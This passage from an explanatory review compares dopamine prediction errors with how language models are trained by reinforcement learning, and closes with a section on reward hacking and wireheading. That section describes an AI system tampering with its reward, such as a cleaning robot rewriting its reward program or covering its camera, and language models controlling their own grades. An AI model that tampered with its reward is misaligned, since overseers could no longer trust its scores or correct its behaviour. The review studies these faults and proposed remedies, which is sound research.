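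The critic also learns, by moving its estimates toward what happened. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that it has to keep learning as the language model changes, because the expected reward depends on the current policy. One kind of error therefore improves both the critic's predictions and the language model's actions, as in the 1990s theories of dopamine.

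PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives a typical limit of 20%. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and has a positive advantage, it stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.12. This limit is part of the policy update and has no counterpart in the TD formula.

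### GRPO and its groups of answers

The critic is often another large network, which makes PPO expensive. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a method without one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on reasoning problems that a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others:

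A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
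|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all 8 answers are correct, each gets a reward of 1, but none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Similarly, a dopamine neuron doesn't respond to fully expected juice, because the reward minus the expected reward is zero. When seven answers are correct and one is wrong, the wrong answer has a large negative advantage, like the dip in a dopamine neuron's firing when expected juice doesn't arrive.

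Groups whose answers all get the same score give no training signal, and they are common. If each answer is correct with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 8, this is less than 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.9. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 math problems and found that 44% of groups of 8 would give no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* used a version of GRPO that filters out such groups.

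Including an answer's own score in the group average is harmless, although it seems to break the rule for baselines. Han and Hu show that it shrinks every update by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for. In the group with 2 correct answers, for example, the seven answers other than a given correct one average 1/7, so that answer's advantage would be 0.857 before dividing by the standard deviation. Including its own score gives 0.75, which is 7/8 as much.

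Dividing by the standard deviation, however, means the model is no longer trained simply to maximize its average success rate. The division doubles the advantages when 4 of 8 answers are correct but triples them when only 1 is, so very easy and very hard problems gain influence. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its advantage is an ordinary reward prediction error, apart from the constant factor.

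However, nothing in GRPO learns to predict. It computes the average from new answers each time and then discards it, whereas an animal's expectation lasts from one day to the next. GRPO also usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues note that an irrelevant opening remark in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. In this respect, GRPO's error is more like the Rescorla-Wagner error, which treats a whole trial as a single event, than the TD error. A model trained without a critic might still develop signals like TD errors, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports activity resembling them inside language models.

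GRPO does only what Coddington and colleagues call policy learning. The standard theory of dopamine is mainly about learning to predict reward, so when developers removed the critic, they removed the part of training that most resembled dopamine.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes further and removes the separate reward model as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have already compared. For each pair, *GAW-PO* (2026) gives the loss as

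loss = −log σ(m), where m = β[log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

The margin, m, is how much more the model has moved from the starting model, π_ref, toward the preferred answer than toward the rejected one. The function σ turns m into a probability, and DPO treats σ(m) as the predicted probability that a rater chooses the preferred answer.

Each pair's update is weighted by 1 − σ(m), the outcome minus the prediction. At the start of training, the model is identical to π_ref, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2 and 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, so the model learns most from pairs it ranks wrongly.

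Here, the model "ranks wrongly" if the preferred answer has become less likely relative to the rejected one since training began. Suppose the preferred answer's probability has fallen from 0.4% to 0.3%, while the rejected answer's has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%. The preferred answer is still more likely, but m is negative, so the model counts as ranking the pair wrongly.

The error in DPO is the same kind that trains a reward model, not a reward prediction error. In standard DPO, the model doesn't write new answers during training, so it has no outcomes of its own to compare with an expectation. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is often called an implicit reward, but the model doesn't receive it as a reward, and no critic predicts it.

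### Rewards, errors, losses and objectives

Of the methods compared here, only PPO and GRPO have something like a reward prediction error. The brain column below follows the standard TD account, which conflicts with the rival theories.

| Role | Animal learning about juice | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The juice | The score, minus any drift penalty | The score |
| Value | D1 activity in the nucleus accumbens | The critic's estimate | No learned value; the group average stands in |
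| Prediction error | Phasic dopamine | The TD error | The score minus the group average |
| Policy | Brain circuits that select actions | The language model | The language model |
| What the error changes | Connections from cortex to striatum | The critic and the language model | The language model |

Dopamine and reward have different counterparts in AI training, although people often equate the two. The juice corresponds to the score, and the dopamine burst corresponds to the difference between the score and the expected score, which comes from the critic or the group average. A model that earns a high score on every answer is not like an animal with constantly high dopamine, because its high scores come to be expected.

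A loss is not a reward prediction error. The pretraining loss is never negative, and it measures how improbable a word was, not whether anything went better than expected. The critic's loss is usually the square of its error, which removes the sign. Errors of +2 and −2 both give a squared error of 4, but the first should raise the critic's estimate and the second should lower it.

The prediction error is the difference between the score an answer receives and the score the critic predicted, not the score itself. When a reward model gives an answer a score of 7, the error is +2 if the critic predicted 5 and −2 if it predicted 9. The same score can therefore make an answer more or less likely in future.

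The TD error isn't an objective that the learner tries to maximize. In the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) define the correct values by a condition called the Bellman equation:

V(now) = E[r + γV(next)]

When this holds in every state, the TD error averages zero. Training is meant to bring the critic to this point, so a large average error is a sign that the critic has more to learn.

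*Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes its learner's objective as maximizing the prediction error, and says this is equivalent to maximizing reward if the prediction stays fixed. Without that condition, a learner could raise the error just by lowering its prediction. If the reward is always 10, lowering the prediction from 10 to 0 raises the error from 0 to 10 without increasing the reward. The paper's method avoids this because the prediction is a running average of recent rewards, and each policy update treats it as fixed.

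### Differences that remain

Even PPO differs from the brain in how it uses its error to change the network. In the standard account, dopamine spreads widely, and each connection changes based on locally available information. AI training uses backpropagation, which works backward through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the output. The difference is limited, though, because the advantage is also a single number that applies to every parameter at once. It multiplies the direction of change that backpropagation calculates for making the chosen token more likely.

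García Fernández and colleagues tested whether a network could find that direction without backpropagation. Their network runs once with random noise in its neurons and once without it. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, a record of its recent activity and of whether the noise made the chosen action more likely. When a reward arrives, the connection changes by

learning rate × prediction error × eligibility trace

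On simple tasks with immediate or delayed rewards, these networks eventually did about as well as networks trained with backpropagation, though they learned more slowly. An older noise-based method did much worse in networks with several layers. A broadcast error can therefore largely substitute for backpropagation in a small network, but these results are little evidence that it could do so in a network the size of a language model.

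The timing of learning differs too. Animals learn throughout life, so an unexpected reward today can change what an animal does tomorrow. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. Bay and Yearick point out that the repeated sampling and updating in GRPO happens during training, not when a user chats with the model. A user's thanks may influence the rest of the conversation, but they don't normally cause a prediction error that changes the parameters. Developers may, however, collect ratings and use them in later training.

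An animal also receives many rewards and punishments in a day, whereas a language model often gets one score for an answer of thousands of tokens. Developers can reward the steps along the way. In *DeepSeekMath*, a version of GRPO that scored each reasoning step did better than one that scored only the finished answer. But scoring the steps requires another reward model, which makes mistakes of its own.

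GRPO can sample eight responses to the same prompt and compare the results. An animal cannot return to the same moment to try something else, so it needs a stored prediction to judge whether an outcome was good. This may be why developers can do without a critic more easily than a brain could.

The discount factor, γ, differs as well. Campbell and colleagues estimated that mice value a reward one second away about half as much as an immediate one. Han and Hu set γ to 1 for language models, as did Mishra and colleagues, so the final score counts in full even for early tokens. Schulman and colleagues discounted rewards for simulated robots, but they did so to reduce noise, not because later rewards mattered less.

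### Comparing training signals with brain scans

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of different training signals with activity in the human brain. Over seven days, 102 adults learned a 13-word artificial language for describing moves in a board game. They heard phrases and sentences, judged whether each was grammatical, and saw a tick or a cross after every judgment. The researchers took brain scans of the participants on the first day and tested them on new sentences on the last.

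The researchers also trained small language models with the same two-layer design on the same language. One learned to predict the next token, a second to classify sentences as grammatical or not, and a third to do both. A fourth, added as a control, learned to classify sentences through reinforcement learning. To compare a model with a brain, the researchers checked whether pairs of sentences that produced similar activity in the model also produced similar activity in the brain.

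The prediction model matched the brain best, even though the participants were learning from feedback. It had the strongest match of the three main models in 8 of 12 brain networks, and it also matched the nucleus accumbens and other areas below the cortex. Its match was also the most reliable. When the researchers trained each model ten times from different starting points, the prediction model's brain maps had an average correlation of about 0.87 with one another, compared with little more than 0.1 for the feedback model's. The reinforcement learning model reached an average accuracy of 96% but had no significant match with the brain.

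The feedback model was more useful for predicting who would learn well. The researchers built a separate model of each participant from their early answers and brain activity, and used it to predict their results on the last day. With early answers alone, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.27. Adding brain activity related to the feedback model raised it to 0.43, but adding activity related to the prediction model did not improve it significantly. The difference between these two versions was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the correlation for the feedback version fell to 0.35 when the researchers compared brain areas of similar size.

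The feedback model used supervised learning rather than reward learning. It received the correct label for each sentence and did not predict reward. The participants' feedback also gave them more information than a reward normally would, because in a yes-or-no task a cross after a wrong judgment reveals the right answer. The models differed in more than their training signal. For example, the prediction model saw only grammatical sentences, although a version trained on as many sentences as the feedback model gave the same match.

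The study tested whether models and brains represented sentences in similar ways, and did not measure dopamine or prediction errors. A brain could learn from reward prediction errors and still represent sentences more like a model trained to predict text. Yang and colleagues say their results do not rule out a role for reinforcement learning in learning a language. It is also hard to generalize from the reward-trained model's failure to commercial systems, because that model learned the language from reward alone, whereas developers normally apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text.

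## Value and prediction-error signals inside trained language models

The training software computes the prediction errors in PPO and GRPO, and the model never receives them as input. But a trained model may compute similar signals of its own while it writes. For example, it may estimate how likely its answer is to succeed, which is like a value, and produce a signal when that estimate changes, which is like a TD error.

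### Predicting success from inside the model

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), reports a search for both signals. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. The researchers call each position in this list a neuron. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read one layer's hidden state and predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the probe by TD learning, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and left the language model unchanged.

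Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the neurons that had the smallest weights. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and predicted success about as well from less than 1% of the neurons as from all of them. They call the remaining neurons value neurons, and found them in several models and in math, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

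The predictions were better than chance but far from exact. The researchers measured them by the AUC, the chance that a question the model went on to answer correctly gets a higher prediction than one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, while asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52. But the length of the question alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. The comparison also used whichever amount of pruning worked best for the value neurons. In a separate test on finished answers, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

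### Silencing the value neurons

A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top-ranked ones, 1% of the neurons in a single layer, to zero. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard math test. The table gives its accuracy after the researchers silenced different groups of neurons of the same size in that layer.

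| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons a next-token probe relied on | Neurons a pruning method ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Silencing value neurons clearly does serious damage, but the reason is less clear. A language model predicts the next token, yet it did just as well without the neurons that a next-token probe relied on. The neurons most useful to a probe are therefore not always the ones the model needs for the same task, and value neurons might matter to the model for some reason other than representing value.

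Silencing value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on grade-school math from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Recall of facts hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. This suggests that the neurons matter specifically for reasoning, but answers that involve reasoning are also usually longer, so damage has more chances to spoil them. If each token had a 1 in 500 chance of being ruined, a 5-token answer would be intact 99% of the time and a 500-token answer only 37%.

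Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary rather than conclusive evidence of cause. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different neurons. Some value neurons may also carry unusually large numbers, so silencing them could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. Silencing four other kinds of unusually large or influential components in layer 2 lowered accuracy by at most 11.4 points, but this does not rule out some overlap with the value neurons. The researchers did not study models above 32 billion parameters or open-ended writing. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not report its results.

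### Signals that follow the TD error

To look for a prediction error, Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the share of correct endings as the value at that point. For example, if 3 of 10 endings are correct before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the value rises from 0.3 to 0.8. There is no reward in the middle of an answer and the discount factor was almost 1, so the TD error is about 0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state averaged over the paragraph. Again, a small share of the neurons was enough to make the prediction, and they named these dopamine neurons.

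One such neuron, in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. When the researchers silenced the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, these peaks and dips moved to different places, while silencing the same number of random neurons changed little. These are individual examples, and the overall match was much weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across layers for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15.

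Even a weak signal can help a model choose between possible next steps. At the end of each paragraph, the researchers had a model write four continuations and kept the one with the highest dopamine probe score. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The best alternative on average, which used the model's own estimate of whether each continuation was correct, reached 67.3%. But the best alternative varied by model, and the probe beat each model's best by only 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points. The probe also came from the layer that worked best. A probe trained on MATH500 still helped on easier math problems, raising accuracy from 90.7% to 94.4%.

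### Whether "dopamine neuron" is the right name

Xu and colleagues trained their probe to predict the TD error and then kept the neurons it relied on most. If the hidden state contained any information about the error, this procedure was almost certain to find neurons whose activity resembled it. Biological dopamine neurons, by contrast, were already a distinct group of cells, with their own chemistry and connections, before anyone compared them with the TD error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, writing that the names describe similar computational roles but do not establish a biological correspondence.

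Unlike dopamine in the standard account, these neurons also do not change connections. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, however active its "dopamine neurons" are, and ordinary training software does not use their activity to calculate updates. A closer test would be to raise their activity after one kind of step and see whether the model takes that kind of step more often later in the answer. Xu and colleagues leave such experiments for future work.

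The name "value neuron" is easier to defend, because a value is only a prediction and does not have to change anything. These neurons also seem to exist before any reward learning. More than 40% of the top 1% of value neurons in a base model were still in the top 1% in each of two models trained from it with reinforcement learning, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Pretraining on text therefore seems to teach a model something about its own chances of success, although the pretraining objective contains no reward.

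### Learning from rewards in the prompt

Language models can also learn from a prompt without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors during in-context learning in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token.

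In one game, the model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again for a reward. The prompt recorded its earlier choices and rewards. After 7 random rounds, the model played another 23 and often learned the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. A temporal-difference (TD) learner fitted the larger model's choices better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards (fit scores of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better).

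The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike the probes of Xu and colleagues, it was trained without information about TD errors. One of its features correlated with the fitted learner's TD error (r = 0.58), but Demircan and colleagues chose this feature because it matched the TD error best, so the correlation alone is not strong evidence.

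Their interventions are more convincing. Setting the feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a TD learner. Zeroing the feature that matched the error least in the same layer did not make the model's play less like a TD learner's. Forcing the TD-like feature to a negative value also weakened the signals for value and TD error in later layers. The feature therefore affects later values and choices, which is part of what a prediction error should do. In this respect it is more like dopamine than the "dopamine neurons" are, although it changes the model's activity, not its connections.

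TD errors can involve things other than reward. In another experiment from the same study, the model read a random walk among 15 named places, grouped into three clusters. TD learning can use errors about places to predict which ones will come up soon. One feature matched this kind of error (r = 0.60) much better than any feature matched simple surprise at the next place (r = 0.18). Silencing the best TD-like feature lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%.

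These results come from one language model, and the researchers trained separate autoencoders for each task. They also do not know how the model computes the signals. Still, the experiments suggest that training a network to predict text can produce something like TD learning inside it.

### Fast learning in the prefrontal cortex

The brain may also be able to learn quickly without changing its connections. In the theory of meta-reinforcement learning (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), slow learning driven by dopamine gives the prefrontal cortex this ability. The prefrontal cortex forms loops with the striatum and other regions, so its activity can carry information about recent actions and rewards from one moment to the next. Over many related tasks, dopamine adjusts the connections in these loops until they can learn a new task through changes in activity alone.

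The researchers demonstrated this with an artificial network that chose between two options, each with its own chance of reward. They trained it on many such problems, using reward prediction errors to adjust its connections, then froze the connections. On new problems, the network still tried both options and gradually settled on the better one. It learned faster if the two chances had always added up to 1 during training, because a result from one option then revealed something about the other. In a similar task, the learning rate that described the network's choices was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its connections.

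The theory also offers an explanation for a 1949 experiment in which Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and replaced them with a new pair after six trials. The monkeys learned the first pairs slowly, but after long practice they needed only one trial to learn which object hid the food. DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* explains that they had learned to pick at random the first time, then choose the object that had hidden the food, regardless of its position. The artificial network could learn the same strategy with images, although only 14 of 50 trained networks reached the best performance.

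Meta-reinforcement learning can also explain why dopamine sometimes reflects more than an animal has directly experienced. In one experiment, only one of two targets gave juice, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. When a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had tried that target again. A simple TD learner would have to try the other target before updating its prediction for it. According to Wang and colleagues, dopamine neurons get their prediction from the prefrontal network, which has learned that the targets swap together.

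Wang and colleagues also suggest that dopamine may carry information about recent rewards into the prefrontal network. In a simulation, raising or lowering this signal shifted the network's choices even though its connections were frozen, much as stimulating or blocking dopamine had shifted animals' choices. If this is right, dopamine can influence learning by changing the network's activity as well as its connections, and a language model's fixed parameters are a weaker reason to doubt that it has a counterpart to dopamine. The counterpart would still need to affect later learning, as the feature that Demircan and colleagues found does.

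*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested part of the theory in mice. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, they learned to follow recent rewards. The researchers used light to block a molecule needed to strengthen connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. In five mice, blocking it throughout training slowed this learning compared with five controls. In five mice that were already experts, blocking it had no detectable effect. But silencing the region's activity before a choice made expert mice largely ignore recent rewards when choosing.

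These results fit a slow learner that changes connections and a fast one that relies on activity. They don't show that dopamine drives the slow learning, because the experiment didn't manipulate dopamine. The light also didn't block every way connections can change.

Language models have a similar division between slow training, which changes parameters, and fast learning from a prompt. But in the brain theory, reward drives the slow learning, whereas Llama's TD-like features apparently came from learning to predict text. A TD-like signal inside a trained network is therefore poor evidence about which kind of error trained it.

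The fast and slow learners also interact differently. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the prefrontal network supplies the prediction used to calculate the dopamine error, so what the fast learner has learned affects how the slow one learns. Even if a language model has an accurate internal estimate of its chance of success, GRPO does not use that estimate to calculate the update.

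## How reward signals are exploited: addiction, reward hacking and wireheading

Writers on AI safety sometimes compare a misbehaving AI system to an addict, a comparison that covers several different faults. A drug may corrupt the prediction error, a learner may gain control of its own reward, or the reward may work as designed but measure the wrong thing. Brains and AI systems differ in how prone they are to each fault.

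### A prediction error that never reaches zero

In ordinary TD learning, a reward stops causing learning once the learner fully expects it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs remove this limit. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however much the animal expected the drug. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the drug adds a surge, D, that no prediction can cancel. In slightly simplified form, the error becomes

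δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The error is the larger of the two quantities, so it never falls below D. Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.2, with γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The table compares the drug with a natural reward of 1.2.

| Trial | Error, natural reward | Value afterwards | Error, drug | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
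| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 10.75 |

For three trials the drug looks like a slightly larger reward. After that, its value rises by 0.1 with every dose. Without the minimum, the formula would only add D, so the value would settle at 1.2 and the error would disappear.

Redish used a much smaller surge in his simulations, 0.025 compared with a reward of 1, so the simulated user at first took the drug for its ordinary reward and became addicted gradually. As the price rose, use of the drug fell only about half as steeply as use of a natural reward. The user could still choose a good enough alternative, much as people choose cocaine less often when researchers offer them more money instead. Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without limit in a real brain,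 because the body compensates for drugs. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, values stayed finite and the results were similar.

The model predicts that experienced users will have two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers had already seen this in rats trained with cocaine. However, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports that a later study found the two surges in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, so the brain does not seem to combine them as simply as the model's formula does.

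### Do drugs escape blocking?

A more distinctive prediction is that Kamin's blocking effect should not occur with drugs. Even when one cue already predicts the drug, the error is at least D, so the animal should also learn to associate a second cue with the drug.

In the first test, in 2007, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found ordinary blocking with cocaine. Marks and colleagues tested a related prediction in 2010. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's formula, every dose produces a positive error, so the remaining lever should still have gained value, but the rats pressed it less.

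Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to quiet the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. In the blocking groups, one cue came with the reward for 10 days, then that cue and a second one came with it for 4 more. They then let the rats press a lever that turned on the second cue, and measured the share of all presses that went to that lever, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

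With food, the share was 0.59 in the blocking group and 0.69 in rats for which the first cue had not predicted the reward, so blocking occurred. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 in the blocking group and 0.55 in the comparison group. But neither nicotine group clearly preferred the lever, so there may have been no learning to block, and the difference in blocking between food and nicotine was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

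The best evidence for Redish comes from the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. Their share was 0.91 for that cue and 0.74 for the second. This drop was not statistically significant, whereas the eight strongest responders to food showed a significant drop, from 0.92 to 0.66. But with only seven rats, the test could easily have missed a real drop. Redish takes the result as support for his model in a minority of animals, which would fit the fact that most people who try drugs do not become addicted. He also writes that most of the nicotine rats showed normal blocking, but Jaffe and colleagues found no blocking in the nicotine group as a whole.

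*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's central claim, that dopamine neurons come to respond more to drug cues than to other cues. Rats learned that one tone predicted sugar water, another predicted an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third predicted nothing. The researchers recorded how the same 21 neurons responded to all three. The neurons responded equally to the sugar and opioid tones, although the rats could tell them apart and would work harder for the opioid. A second experiment, which compared water with water plus the opioid, also found no difference.

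The opioid, remifentanil, did seem to strengthen the neurons' responses in general. Dopamine neurons in treated rats responded more strongly than those in untreated rats to the tone that predicted sugar, to the tone that predicted nothing and to the sugar itself. Remifentanil is not an ideal test of Redish's formula, which assumes a brief surge, because the drug took about 10 seconds to affect the neurons and acted over tens of seconds. Still, the evidence as a whole is against Redish's original model.

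Addiction also does not seem to depend on a single value. In Serge Ahmed's laboratory, rats would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, but most chose saccharin when they could have either. Redish suggests that different decision systems control behavior in the two tests, and that habit probably drives the lever pressing while planning drives the choice. Keramati and Gutkin (2013) modeled a similar conflict in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*. In their model, drugs gradually bias low-level habits toward drug use, even when the user places a low value on the drug at a more abstract level.

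Redish's model also has difficulty explaining gambling addiction. The review *Disordered gambling* points out that the model implies only drugs can create an addicted state. Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including a dopamine surge.

### Looking for the same fault in AI training

Ordinary AI training has no close counterpart to D, the level below which the drug keeps the prediction error from falling. Suppose a bug adds 0.2 to the score of every answer. In PPO the critic learns to expect the extra 0.2, and in GRPO the group average rises by 0.2, so the prediction errors return to what they would have been without the bug. To imitate the drug, a bug would have to keep the error at 0.2 or above however high the expected score became. The critic's estimates would then climb without limit, like the value of the drug. The language model would be less affected,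 because if every answer had the same error of 0.2, the updates would cancel out on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

A milder fault occurs in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and updates those estimates using the highest estimate among the next actions. The action with the highest estimate is often one whose value the learner has overestimated. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 0.5. Unlike D, this bias shrinks as the estimates improve with experience.

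Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to reproduce addiction in Q-learning agents that played the game Snake on an 8-by-8 grid. The snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits the wall or itself. Ordinary seeds gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. "Drugs" gave more reward but made it grow much faster. In one version a drug gave a reward of 30 and added 4 squares, and in another it gave 120 and added 8.

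A drug immediately gives the snake more points than a seed does, but it also makes the snake grow more, which leaves less space. The snake starts 4 squares long and can grow by 60 squares, so it could score 60 × 20 = 1,200 by eating only seeds, but only 15 × 30 = 450 by eating only the weaker drug. After up to 22,000 rounds of training, agents in both drug versions scored worse than agents for which the drug did nothing. The agents in the drug versions ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

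These agents did not have the fault Redish described, because Behzadan and colleagues made the drug a larger reward, which a learner can fully predict, and set no minimum on the prediction error. The experiment also did not meet their own mathematical condition for guaranteed addiction. If a drug gives k times the reward of a seed, the condition on this grid is (k − 1)/γ > 60. With γ = 0.9, k would have to be above 55, but the highest value they used was 6. Agents that settle for quick rewards because they have not learned a better strategy are a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that more exploration could fix it.

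### Taking control of the reward

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Redish writes that animals would pass up many other rewards for this stimulation, and that people later did much the same. People could also describe how it felt, and the stimulation they sought most was not always the most pleasant. The term wireheading comes from these experiments.

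An electrode excites whatever is near it, but researchers can now stimulate dopamine neurons alone. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation. Mice press less for food as they become full, but they did not become sated with the stimulation. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed, the mice adjusted their rate of pressing.

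In mice, compulsive self-stimulation can depend on how the brain responds to harm as well as on the reward. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), mice learned to stimulate their dopamine neurons by poking their noses into a hole, and then every third stimulation came with a shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on. The two groups had behaved somewhat differently during training but had been willing to work about equally hard for the stimulation. The mice that carried on had weaker responses to the shock in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in defensive reactions. Quieting this area in the mice that had cut back made them persist, and activating it in the persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation.

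On the standard account, a rat that stimulates its dopamine neurons produces a prediction error, whereas an AI system that tampers with its score produces a reward. The difference matters once the learner expects the result. The AI system's critic, which predicts reward, would learn to predict the inflated score, and the prediction error would fall to zero. The system would keep tampering, because any other action would now be worse than expected. But it would not value tampering more each time, unlike Redish's simulated addict, which values the drug more with each dose. Real brains may lie between the two, since the mice in Campbell and colleagues' study released less dopamine in response to laser stimulation when an odor had predicted it.

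In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyze when an AI system has an incentive to tamper with its reward process. They distinguish between changing the program that calculates the reward and corrupting the information that program receives. For example, a cleaning robot could rewrite the program to reward doing nothing, or cover its camera so that no dirt is visible.

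One solution the researchers propose is for the system to judge possible futures by its present reward function. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each room it cleans, but could change the program to give itself 100 for doing nothing. If it plans to maximize the number it will receive, it will make the change. If it judges both futures by the present program, doing nothing is worth 0 and cleaning ten rooms is worth 10, so it cleans. This does not stop the robot from covering the camera, because the present program would still score the room as clean. To prevent that, the researchers propose basing reward on the system's best estimate of the state of the world rather than directly on its sensor readings. Both solutions suit a system that plans ahead, but a simpler learner that repeats whatever brought reward could still learn to tamper by accident.

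### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control of their reward. They first proved that tampering is the best policy under certain conditions. Suppose a learner can always tamper to get the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most 0.8. Each step of honest work loses at least 0.2, which the learner cannot recover later because it could have earned 1 on every later step anyway. The proof assumes that tampering is always possible and never carries a penalty. It also describes the best policy, which a real learner may not find.

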